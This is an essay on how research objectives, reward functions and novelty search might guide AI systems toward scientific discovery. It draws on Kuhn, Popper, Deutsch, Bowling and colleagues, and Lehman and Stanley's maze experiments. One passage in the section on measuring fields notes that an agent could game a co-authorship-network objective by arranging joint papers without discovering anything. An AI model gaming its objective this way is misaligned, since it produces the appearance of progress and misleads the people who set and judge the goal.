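A new field needs some way to tell good work from bad. The philosopher and historian Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists largely share their standards but can reasonably disagree about how to apply them. Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five:

- accuracy, or agreement with existing observations
- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories
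- scope well beyond what the theory was designed to explain
- simplicity, which brings order to phenomena that would otherwise seem unrelated
- fruitfulness in revealing new phenomena or relationships

Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy did badly on some of these standards. It was no more accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It also conflicted with the accepted physics, which relied on a stationary Earth to explain how stones fall and water pumps work. Whether it was simpler depended on what people counted. Predicting a planet's position took about the same work in both systems, but Copernicus could explain the general pattern of its motion with one circle where Ptolemy needed two.

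Even on accuracy alone, two competing theories can each do better on different facts. The oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances in chemical reactions, while the older phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. A chemist who compared the two on accuracy had to decide which facts mattered more.

Combining the standards into one objective raises a further problem. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on accuracy, B, C, A on simplicity, and C, A, B on scope. Then A beats B on two of the three standards, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so counting standards gives no winner. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's general version of this problem, which applies Arrow's impossibility theorem to science. If Okasha is right, no procedure that meets certain desirable conditions can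 turn the separate rankings into one overall ranking. A system could instead score each theory numerically on each standard and add the scores, but somebody would have to choose the scales and weights, which would bring back the disagreements Kuhn describes.

Kuhn wrote in his earlier book, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), that the standards usually shift when a *paradigm* changes (the framework of theories, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares). McMullin, in *Rationality and Paradigm Change in Science*, argues that whether they shift depends on how deep the change is. The discovery of X-rays changed laboratory practice but not the way scientists judged theories. The two sides in the oxygen dispute also used much the same standards, though they may have weighted them differently. The long change from Copernicus to Newton went deeper, because Galileo's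 followers used measurement, mathematics and idealised cases in ways that Aristotelians considered illegitimate. McMullin suggests that one such revolution may have been enough, since scientists still use roughly Newton's methodology. The philosophers Larry Laudan and Dudley Shapere disagree, and think that standards change gradually along with theories, with no fixed limit on how far they can change.

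Successful prediction is the best candidate for a standard that carries over. Kuhn himself considered accuracy the most nearly decisive of the five, largely because scientists are unwilling to give up the power to predict and explain. Kekulé changed the rules about molecules, but Wiggins points out that chemists could judge his ring by whether it explained the chemical data, a test they already used. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, makes the stronger claim that the norms of science are reliable ways of reaching the truth, although scientists still need judgement to weigh them. *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values* objects to calling the standards "values" because the word suggests that people may choose them freely.

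People who hold different theories can also judge a claim by whether an intervention based on it works. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands, and deaths from childbed fever fell sharply. Many doctors rejected his ideas, but they could have counted the deaths without accepting any theory of infection.

These standards work better as a final check than as a guide to the search, because a new framework may take decades to do well on them. Kuhn thinks that Kepler would never have made his improvements if he had not found other reasons to prefer a Sun-centred system. Asimov Press notes that Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's rival theory at first explained the known data about equally well, and that Einstein's later proved more fruitful. An AI system that immediately discarded every framework without a lead in accuracy would have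 lost both Sun-centred astronomy and special relativity.

### Measuring the birth of a field

Some researchers study new fields through records of who publishes with whom. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) built co-authorship networks for nine fields, which ranged from 2,292 to 333,990 authors. They fitted the number of links between co-authors, *E*, to the number of authors, *N*, with the formula *E* = *E*₀*N*^α. The average number of links per author stays the same as a field grows if α is 1, but rises by about 28% with each doubling of authors if α is 1.36.

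| Field | Years covered | α | Authors at the transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 influenza | 1988–2011 | 1.05 | 18 |
| Scrapie and prions | 1960–2005 | 1.12 | 61 |
| Cosmological inflation | 1981–2005 | 1.38 | 114 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1992–2011 | 1.17 | 157 |
| Quantum computing | 1967–2005 | 1.22 | 171 |
| Cosmic strings | 1976–2005 | 1.21 | 228 |
| String theory | 1974–2005 | 1.36 | 915 |
| Nanotechnology | 1990–2010 | 1.36 | 1,460 |
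| Sustainability science | 1974–2009 | 1.27 | 6,285 |

The last column gives the size at which separate groups of co-authors join into a *giant component*, where chains of joint papers connect nearly everyone in the field. In an earlier study by Bettencourt, Kaiser and Jasleen Kaur, only cold fusion had an α consistent with 1. Other laboratories had failed to reproduce that field's central claim that nuclear fusion could occur near room temperature.

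Bettencourt and Kaiser also tested whether all nine fields go through the transition in the same way, using a method from the physics of boiling and freezing. Near the transition, the share of authors in the largest group should vary as |τ|^β, where τ is the fractional difference between the average number of links per author and its critical value. A single value of β, 0.50 ± 0.03, and shared values for two other exponents fitted the nine fields reasonably well. These values suggest that fields near the transition consist of tight groups arranged in a chain, with only weak links between neighbours.

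The evidence for a universal pattern is only suggestive, as Bettencourt and Kaiser say, because the data near the transition were limited and noisy for most of the fields. There is better evidence that the transition itself is common. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the transition in many fields, using more than 189,000 articles, and confirmed the result with a separate collection.

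Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that policymakers could use the transition to identify when a topic has become a full field. It would work badly as an objective for a research agent, partly because the transition comes too late. *Visual Conceptualizations and Models of Science* (2009) summarises the earlier study as finding that networks became denser after a period of discovery, as people began to share concepts and tools. The objective would also have given Mendel no credit, because he worked alone.

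The measure would also be easy to game. A hundred separate groups need only 99 joint papers to form one connected network, and an agent could arrange those papers without discovering anything. Rewards based on citations have a similar weakness. Even without cheating, a connected network shows that people work together, not that they are right. String theory passed the transition long ago but still has no experimental confirmation.

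Researchers could use the measure more safely to test other objectives on past cases, because a system couldn't alter old co-authorship records. For example, they could ask a system to rank the research topics of 1985 using only earlier papers, then check which topics went through the transition. Later papers would show which topics had grown, so the system's training data would have to exclude them too.

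## Whether an objective can refer to knowledge nobody has yet

Nobody in 1855 could have told a research system to invent radio. Some philosophical arguments imply, more generally, that no objective can refer to knowledge nobody has yet. These arguments are based on what it takes to search for something, the limits of prediction, and the concepts people use to state their goals.

### Searching for something unknown

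In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, a young aristocrat of that name asks Socrates how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is. His argument, now called Meno's paradox, has three premises:

1. Either you know the thing you are looking for or you don't.
2. If you know it, you have no need to search.
3. If you don't know it, you can't search, because you wouldn't recognise it if you found it.

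Meno's paradox holds that every search is either unnecessary, because you already know what you are looking for, or impossible, because you don't. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used it to argue that scientists must rely on tacit knowledge, which they have but can't put into words. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, disagreed. *Discussion: The Meno Paradox* (Simon, 1977; first published 1976) rejects the premise that people who know what they are looking for have no problem left to solve. Such people can state a test for a solution without having the solution.

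In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws a square with sides of 2 feet and asks an enslaved boy for the side of a square with twice the area. The first square has an area of 4 square feet, so the new one must have an area of 8. The boy suggests a side of 4 feet, which gives an area of 16, and then 3 feet, which gives 9. He doesn't know the answer (the diagonal of the first square), but he can tell that both guesses are wrong.

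According to Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, Plato's own solution depends on the distinction between knowledge and true belief. People can investigate something while they have only some true beliefs about it. For instance, doctors could investigate cholera long before they knew what it was, because they could usually tell who had it.

Simon's reply works best when the test is as strict as a proof checker. Suppose a program tries to prove a theorem by writing out every string of 100 characters on a 50-character keyboard and sending each one to the checker. If the theorem has a proof of that length, the program will eventually find it. But there are about 10¹⁷⁰ such strings, so even with a complete test for the solution, nearly all of the work of finding a proof remains.

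The reply is weaker for explanations, because a test can reject a bad explanation without being able to confirm a good one. It doesn't apply at all to a question nobody has asked. For example, nobody could have written a test for electromagnetic waves before Maxwell's theory.

In *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, Simon (1987) later considered where new questions come from. He compared finding one to noticing gold while picking wildflowers, and gave an example from his own career. In 1935 he studied how Milwaukee divided its recreation budget between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. Economics had taught him that officials should divide the money so that the last dollar spent on each brought the same return. He saw no sign that they did this, and he couldn't see how they could have compared the returns. This left him wondering how people reason when they can't make the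 calculation that economic theory assumes, a question he was still working on 52 years later.

A research system could look for questions by searching for observations that contradict an accepted theory. It can test whether an observation contradicts the theory, even though nobody knows in advance which questions the search will turn up. Herbert Simon and Deepak Kulkarni built KEKADA, a program that looks for explanations when expectations fail, and used it to simulate Hans Krebs's discovery of how the body makes urea.

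However, readings from a broken instrument can also contradict accepted theory, so a system would need a way to choose among the contradictions. It would also miss questions that don't begin with a contradiction. Maxwell, for example, did not add his extra term because a prediction had failed. In *Problem Solving*, Polanyi (1957) argues that recognising a problem that is solvable and worth solving is itself a discovery.

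### Whether an objective has to predict its result

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the future course of history. According to *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021), his reasoning was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can use scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow. There can therefore be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics. McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation without knowing what people would later learn about growing food.

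Popper supports the second premise by pointing out that we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. If someone could write out tomorrow's theory today, it would already be today's theory. He found this convincing but admitted it was not a logical proof. He said he had such a proof elsewhere, and Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary of it: no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. Popper's conclusion still allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen if a government cuts a tax.

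To turn this into an argument against research objectives, we need another premise:

1. Nobody can predict the content of knowledge that nobody has.
2. To specify a research objective, people must say in advance which results would satisfy it.
3. So nobody can specify an objective for knowledge that nobody has.

The second premise is true only if people have to list the acceptable results to specify an objective. They can instead give a test, which doesn't require predicting the result. For example, anyone can ask a computer for the next trillion digits of π beyond the current record without knowing what those digits are.

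The physicist David Deutsch applies a similar argument to AI. The LessWrong post *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes a passage in which he imagines programmers who want new explanations of dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the programmers list the acceptable explanations and the program produces one of them, that explanation isn't new, because they had to think of it to write the list. This is a good objection to listing acceptable explanations, but it doesn't apply to writing a test for them.

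In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) discusses artificial general intelligence, by which he means a program that can think as people do. Following Popper, he holds that no criterion, including a test, can show that an explanation is true, or even probably true. He adds that objectives are themselves ideas, which people create and improve as they search. A program that has to serve a fixed objective can't adopt a better one.

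Deutsch uses chess as an example, arguing that every improvement in chess programs since Alan Turing's 1948 design has come from narrowing the search to moves likely to lead to a fixed goal. A person can instead play the most interesting move, decide to lose or invent a new game. Deutsch concludes that people who want to build a thinking program will have to stop defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it. In a later exchange, reported in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

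Testable objectives are compatible with Popper's view of truth. An evaluator can reward an explanation for surviving tests it would probably have failed if it were wrong, and Popper thought scientists make progress by testing bold guesses. But several explanations may survive the same tests. The evaluator then needs another criterion, such as simplicity, to choose between them, and people may later find a better criterion. Deutsch's claim that objectives should be open to improvement is therefore more convincing than his claim that testable objectives must be abandoned.

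A system that develops under a fixed criterion also need not have that criterion as its own goal. In Deutsch's account of human evolution, for example, the brain evolved because preserving cultural knowledge benefited the genes, yet the result was people who can choose their own aims. He objects to repeating this process with programs because he thinks it would cause vast suffering and the programs might end up in a culture that suppresses new ideas, but he doesn't say it is impossible.

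In 2026, models trained partly on rewards found mathematical proofs that nobody had found before. This counts against any broader claim that training on rewards can't lead to new knowledge. People supplied most of the problems, so the results don't settle whether such systems can choose good objectives.

### Goals stated in today's concepts

Even a test has to be stated in some set of concepts. An AI system states its goals and hypotheses in a *representation*, the set of variables and concepts available to it. If future knowledge depends on a concept that the representation lacks, no goal stated in that representation can include that concept.

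Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, describe an ordinary AI task as a problem, a representation, an objective, a set of tools and an evaluator, all of which people supply. They point out that a fixed representation can't express a variable it omits. If a system had only Farr's variables of elevation and air quality, nobody could give it an objective about water. They suggest some warning signs of a missing variable, such as every explanation needing special exceptions for the same cases. In their account of discovery, the problem, the representation and even the evaluator can change during the research.

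The philosopher Jerry Fodor took the argument further, claiming that we have no idea how anyone could learn a richer system of concepts than the one they already have (quoted in Epoché Magazine's *Merleau-Ponty, Education and the Meno Paradox*). He concluded that people must be born with the underlying structures, which experience only activates. If Fodor is right, a system that starts without the concepts for a discovery can never learn them.

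People can refer to something by its role before they have a concept of what it is. "The cause of cholera" referred to a bacterium before anyone had heard of bacteria, and a doctor could set out to find that cause, whatever it was. An objective can do the same. This works only if someone has already noticed a role to fill, and nobody had noticed the one that radio would fill.

Fodor's argument can also be answered in the case of computers. A general-purpose programming language can express any rule that a computer can follow, so a system that writes programs can define variables its designers never thought of. The practical limit is the size of the search. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of 1,000 bits, so a system is unlikely to find a concept that takes 1,000 bits to define unless it builds up to it through simpler concepts. The system also needs the right data. No program could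 have used a table of elevations to work out which company supplied water to each house in London, so the system would have had to collect new records.

### Leaving room for unknown hypotheses

Probabilities have the same limit as goals. A *prior* is a set of probabilities that someone assigns to hypotheses before seeing new evidence, and it can include only hypotheses that someone has stated. One remedy is to add a *catch-all hypothesis* that none of the others is true.

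Suppose a doctor in 1850 assigns a probability of 0.6 to bad air being the cause of cholera, 0.3 to bad diet and 0.1 to something else. A cluster of deaths then occurs around one water pump. The doctor thinks such a cluster had a probability of 0.01 if bad air was the cause and 0.02 if bad diet was. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the matching probability of the evidence, which gives 0.006 for both bad air and bad diet, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

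The doctor also has to estimate how probable the cluster would be under the catch-all, but "something else" doesn't predict anything in particular. If the estimate is 0.001, the catch-all ends up with a probability of less than 1%, and if it is 0.5, about 81%. The doctor has no good way to choose between these estimates without thinking of a specific alternative, such as contaminated water.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported as well as the accepted one, and that later scientists adopted. He calls these *unconceived alternatives*. In the early nineteenth century, the evidence for Newton's theory of gravity also fitted general relativity, which nobody had thought of. Stanford's argument is a reason to give the catch-all a substantial probability, though one can object that scientists now search for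 alternatives much more thoroughly. His argument doesn't establish what that probability should be, because historians can count only the alternatives that somebody eventually found.

Economists have studied how a person should revise their probabilities when they think of a new possibility. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) gives the best-known rule, which is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities. If the new possibility gets probability *p*, the probability of each old one is multiplied by (1 − *p*). Ordinary Bayesian learning also keeps these ratios, among the possibilities that remain after some are ruled out.

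Suppose another doctor has no catch-all and thinks bad air is twice as likely as bad diet. The table shows two ways of adding contaminated water.

| Hypothesis | Before | After, if *p* = 0.1 | After, if *p* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad air | 2/3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bad diet | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Contaminated water | not considered | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Bad air is still twice as likely as bad diet in both columns, so the rule allows either one. It doesn't determine how much probability the new hypothesis should get, and the amount can matter a great deal. Suppose the cluster of deaths had a probability of 0.5 if contaminated water was the cause. After taking the cluster into account, the doctor gives water a probability of about 81% if *p* was 0.1, but only about 4% if *p* was 0.001. A doctor with a catch-all hypothesis could take the new hypothesis's probability from it without changing the others,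 but the catch-all's probability was also a guess.

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state of the world specifies what each available act would lead to. Two treatments that can each cure or do nothing give 2² = 4 states. If a doctor then learns that either treatment can also have a dangerous side effect, there are 3² = 9 states. The doctor's attitude to risk and the relative probabilities of the original events stay the same, but the model does not determine the total probability of the five new states.

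Karni and Vierø (2016) model people who expect to discover things they can't yet imagine. These people's choices reveal how likely they think such a discovery is and how good or bad they expect it to be. An objective can therefore put a value on exploration without naming what it will find. But that value depends on what the person expects of the unknown, and the model provides no way to check whether those expectations are reasonable.

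Philosophers disagree about whether the old ratios should always stay the same. In the 1860s, Kelvin used the rate at which the Earth loses heat to calculate that it was at most 400 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactivity, which nobody knew about. Realising that rocks might produce their own heat would have been a good reason to consider an older Earth more likely relative to a younger one, even before anyone measured that heat, so keeping the old ratio would have been a mistake. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the rule so that a discovery can rule out states that previously seemed possible.

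### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that people can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. This seems to conflict with the idea that some research goals are impossible to state, since under the hypothesis every goal has a matching reward.

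*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. In the paper, a *history* is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a set of preferences between gambles over histories, such as a 50% chance of one history and a 50% chance of another. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the hypothesis holds for any preferences that meet the first four conditions in the table. These are the standard conditions for rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s. If the reward may depend only on the current step, the hypothesis holds if and only if the preferences meet all five.

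| Condition | What it requires | A research goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on how a cure compares with a theory of dark matter |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Ranking theories by majority vote among standards, which can go in a circle |
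| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same chance of C doesn't change which is better | Maximising discoveries within a limit on the average number of accidents |
| Continuity | If A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any chance of a disaster, however small, for any discovery |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step *t* before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a fixed number γ(*t*), from 0 to 1 | Wanting two different experiments, in either order |

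The accident limit breaks independence. Suppose a laboratory will accept at most one accident on average. Plan A leads to 5 discoveries and 1 accident, and plan B to 10 discoveries and 2 accidents, so the laboratory chooses A. Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead. A then gives an average of 2.5 discoveries and 0.5 accidents, and B gives 5 discoveries and 1 accident. Both are within the limit, so the laboratory now chooses B.

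If a goal meets the first four conditions, every history *h* has a utility *u(h)*, and the best gamble is the one with the highest expected utility. The reward for a new step *t* after history *h* is then the resulting change in utility, *u(h·t)* − *u(h)*. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

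The fifth condition allows a simpler reward, *r(t)*, that depends only on the current step. The utility of a history that begins with step *t* is then

*u(t·h)* = *r(t)* + γ(*t*)*u(h)*

Goals that involve variety can break this condition. Suppose a researcher can run two experiments, each either *a* or *b*, and always prefers one of each. The formula requires *u(b)* > *u(a)* because *ab* is better than *aa*, but it also requires *u(a)* > *u(b)* because *ba* is better than *bb*. They can't both be true, so no reward of this kind expresses the goal. This matters for any objective that rewards novelty, because an experiment is new only the first time. The usual fix is to include a record of past experiments in the agent's observations, so that running *a* for the first time and repeating it count as different steps.

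Critics of the reward hypothesis mostly object to the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing a goal as a reward requires assuming that all its outcomes are comparable and can be measured on one scale. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes a related case against using a single number, in reply to the claim that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general. Bowling and colleagues agree that several rewards can express goals that a single reward can't, but add that such goals violate at least one of the conditions. They also argue that people's irrational behaviour doesn't refute the hypothesis, because people can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

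Completeness is the hardest condition to accept for open-ended research. It requires the person to have a preference between any two possible results, including results they wouldn't yet understand.

### Rewards that exist but that nobody can write down

In a formal sense, a reward function can cover knowledge that nobody has. Maxwell's 1865 paper is a sequence of characters that was already possible in 1855. A function that scores that sequence 1 and every other sequence 0 also existed mathematically in 1855. But nobody could have written the function down without first writing the paper, which is Deutsch's point about lists.

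The outcome of chess under perfect play is similarly fixed but unknown. Mathematicians have proved that either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw, but nobody knows which is true.

Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing a reward from preferences that meet their conditions, but it needs those preferences as input. Someone in 1855 would have had to say how Maxwell's paper compared with other physics papers that nobody had written yet, and some of those preferences might lose their meaning once the concepts behind them changed. The set of possible observations is also fixed from the start. A new instrument might produce signals that fit the old format, but nobody would have had a reason to prefer one signal to another before learning what they meant.

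But a designer doesn't have to write the whole function in advance. In a second version of their theorem, Bowling and colleagues separate the designer who has the goal from the agent that pursues it. The designer can see things that the agent can't, and supplies the reward as results arrive. The objective can then be to produce results that the designer will rate highly, and nobody has to describe those results beforehand. Simon's reply to Meno applies here too, with a person's judgement as the test.

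Most physicists accepted Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism only after Hertz's experiments in the late 1880s. A reward based on their opinion in 1865 would have undervalued the theory, and one based on Hertz's results would have come more than twenty years later.

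## Stepping stones and the search for novelty

A reward can mislead a search even when people know exactly what they want and can measure how close each attempt comes. Suppose a robot starts 6 metres from the exit of a maze. One corridor ends at a wall 1 metre from the exit, and the only open route first leads 10 metres away. If a search ranks robots by how close to the exit they finish, a robot stuck at the wall outranks every robot on the open route until one gets within 1 metre, so a search that keeps the highest scorers will fill up with robots stuck there.

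Researchers in evolutionary computation, which improves a population of candidates by repeatedly selecting and varying them, call this *deception*. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, define a deceptive problem as one in which a reasonable algorithm that follows the score won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull their fingers apart. To get out, they first have to push their fingers together, which seems to make things worse. Giving extra weight to the best attempts, as TTT-Discover does, doesn't remove the problem, because the robots at the wall are the best attempts.

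### The stepping-stone argument

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, claim that ambitious goals are usually deceptive. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. A search can reach an ambitious goal only through a series of intermediate results, or *stepping stones*.
2. The stepping stones usually don't resemble the goal.
3. An objective that measures closeness to the goal therefore gives the stepping stones low scores.
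4. A search that keeps only high scorers discards them.
5. So searching directly for an ambitious goal usually fails.

Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* treats achievement as a search. A painter, for example, finds a masterpiece among all possible images. The book makes a much stronger claim about stepping stones: "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) quotes this line from a talk by Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind. She added that nobody in the 1800s could have reached the personal computer by improving the abacus, because getting there required the vacuum tube, which came from radio.

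The vacuum tube supports the argument. John Fleming, who had worked for an electric light company, realised that a modified lamp could detect radio signals, according to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series on invention. His tube dates from 1904, and Lee de Forest's 1906 version could also amplify. Knowen's *Vacuum Tube Electronics* notes that ENIAC, an early electronic computer, used 18,000 tubes in 1945. An objective that measured speed at arithmetic would have scored Fleming's tube at zero. Computers could be built without tubes, since Konrad Zuse's Z3 of 1941 used relays, but relays came from the telegraph and telephone.

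Some experimental evidence also comes from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked and building on one another's results. Users found recognisable cars, butterflies and faces, but the pictures just before these often looked nothing like them. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley made such pictures the targets from the start. Lehman and Stanley report that the same algorithm could not effectively evolve them again. But people chose the pictures on the website, so their judgement may have mattered as much as the lack of a target.

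The sentence from the book is false as a universal claim. The Wright brothers invented a propeller shaped like a wing, a workable control system and an aluminium engine for their aeroplane, as The Engines of Our Ingenuity describes. Thomas Edison invented a bulb and a whole system for supplying light, according to American Heritage. Robert Goddard had written about sending a rocket to the Moon before he launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. The Apollo programme later landed people there by pursuing a fixed target with a deadline.

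Protein structure prediction is a harder case for the argument because researchers were aiming for a score. Since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted the structures of proteins from their amino-acid sequences, and the organisers have compared the predictions with laboratory measurements that had not yet been published. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of experiments for many proteins. Yet it relied on an attention mechanism that researchers had developed for translation and on a public archive of protein structures that biologists had started in 1971.

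These cases suggest that a fixed target works when most of the stepping stones already exist and the remaining steps each raise the score. By 1903 the Wrights had petrol engines and the results of earlier glider flights to build on, while an inventor who wanted a computer in 1850 had no electronics. The historical cases can't show how often a search without a target would do better, because people remember the odd inventions that led to something useful and forget the many that didn't.

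### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed an algorithm that ignores the goal while it searches. *Novelty search* rewards candidates for doing something different from earlier ones:

1. Run each candidate *x* and record a *behaviour description*, *b(x)*, which is usually a list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, it might be the coordinates where the robot stops.
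2. Compare *b(x)* with the behaviours of the current population and of an *archive* of earlier candidates that were novel when they appeared.
3. Calculate the candidate's novelty, ρ(*x*), as its average distance from its *k* nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ: ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ dist(*b(x)*, *b*(μᵢ)).
4. Add the candidate to the archive if ρ(*x*) exceeds a threshold.
5. Choose the most novel candidates as parents, vary them and repeat.

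Suppose earlier robots stopped at 1, 2, 3 and 10 metres along a corridor, and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres is 0.5 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 0.5. One that stops at 7 metres is 3 and 4 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 3.5. The algorithm ranks the robot at 7 metres higher even if the exit is at 2.6 metres, because it checks for the exit only to determine when to stop.

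Lehman and Stanley use the example of a robot learning to walk to explain why searching for novelty might still lead to useful results. At first the robot gets credit for each new way of falling over. Once it has used up the easy ways to fall, it can do something new only by staying upright for longer. There are far fewer behaviours to try than controllers, because physics limits what the robot can do and many different controllers produce the same behaviour.

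### The maze experiments

In the original tests, a small neural network controlled a simulated robot with distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed towards the exit. Lehman and Stanley evolved the networks with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small networks and gradually adds connections. They varied only how NEAT chose parents. The table shows how many runs reached the exit.

| Maze | Runs per method | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random choice |
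|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard | 40 | 39 | 3 | 4 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 100 | 5 | 2 | not reported |

Novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, about a third of the 56,334 needed by the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. On the hard maze, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing parents at random. In a separate test with a simulated two-legged robot, controllers from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for controllers from a search that rewarded distance walked.

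The hard maze trapped any search that rewarded closeness to the goal, so it could not show how common such traps are. Lehman and Stanley later tested 360 random mazes, using short programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search solved significantly more of them than either alternative. But no method reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route was over 80 steps, so novelty search also struggled with specific, distant goals.

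### Prior knowledge in the behaviour description

Whoever writes the behaviour description decides which differences count. *Agent Spaces* (2021) argues that the variety produced by novelty search therefore depends on the user's beliefs. In the maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it stopped, which alone determined success. When they used only the robot's distance from the exit, robots in opposite parts of the maze could count as identical, and novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

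Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, tested this more directly on a 100-by-100 grid. Each candidate had four points that started in one corner, and the goal was to move the first point to the opposite corner. When the description of each candidate included all four points, 29 of 70 runs failed within 2 million evaluations. When it included only the first point, the search took 63,440 evaluations on average.

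They then shrank the set of behaviours by folding the grid in half. Folding it along the diagonal from start to goal paired squares equally far from the goal and counted each pair as one behaviour, and the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. Folding it along the other diagonal left a set of the same size but counted the start and the goal as the same behaviour, and only 6 of 70 runs succeeded.

A good description groups candidates whose descendants have similar chances of success, and people can rarely calculate those chances before solving the problem. Kistemaker and Whiteson conclude that finding a good description may be as hard as the original problem. They also note that describing candidates has an advantage over designing a score, because people need to know only which features matter, not how each one affects success.

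To reduce the dependence on human choices, the method in *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) learns the behaviour description, though a learned description may also leave out what matters. An AI system searching for theories in 1855 would face similar choices. If it described each theory by its predictions for the slow circuits of the time, Maxwell's theory would look almost identical to the older laws. If the description also covered rapidly changing currents, Maxwell's theory would be novel, but so would any false theory with unusual predictions about those currents.

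### Searching a very large space

Removing two outer walls from the hard maze made novelty search almost useless, because robots could keep finding new places in the empty area outside. But in the enclosed maze, Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search worked about as quickly when they described each robot's behavior in more detail, using 200 positions along its route (400 numbers). They think NEAT helped because it tries simple networks first, and simple networks rarely produce complicated wandering.

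Kistemaker and Whiteson offer another explanation, that recording more of a robot's positions in that maze adds little because they are so closely correlated. In the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker, the final position alone worked better than eight positions. The pattern did not hold in a third, star-shaped maze, where the final position alone did worse, perhaps because many robots got stuck in the same narrow corridors by different routes.

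*Novelty search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of behaviours. This is useful because an algorithm can't choose a behaviour directly and can only change a controller or program and observe the resulting behaviour. But if one behaviour in a trillion is useful, uniform sampling takes about a trillion attempts on average to find one.

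*Selection-Expansion* (Chenu, Perrin and colleagues, 2021) found that searches for diversity explore well when small changes to a candidate cause small changes in its behaviour. When small changes cause large ones, the search's success depends heavily on the rules for discarding candidates. This is often the case with computer code, where changing a single character can stop a program from running.

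Lehman and Stanley's remedy was to give credit for novelty only to candidates that meet a minimum standard. A research system could likewise require a theory to fit the accepted data before counting it as new. Maxwell's theory would pass, but so would many useless theories that add effects too small to measure. Later work on open-endedness also requires that an observer can learn from what is new.

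### Whether novelty is an objective

Novelty is an objective in the broad sense, since the search tries to increase it, but Lehman and Stanley prefer to reserve "objective" for a description of where the search should end up. Whichever definition is used, a search for novelty doesn't need a description of the final result. Novelty doesn't favour any fixed region, and a behaviour that scores well at first will score poorly once the search has found others like it.

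In *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, Wiegand (2020) argues that the archive as a whole has a fixed goal even though individual candidates do not. The archive should *cover* the space, so that every point is close to an archived one, and be well *packed*, so that no two archived points are too close together. Wiegand tested this with a simplified novelty search in an unbounded five-dimensional space. Coverage stopped improving within 500 generations, but his measure of packing kept rising.

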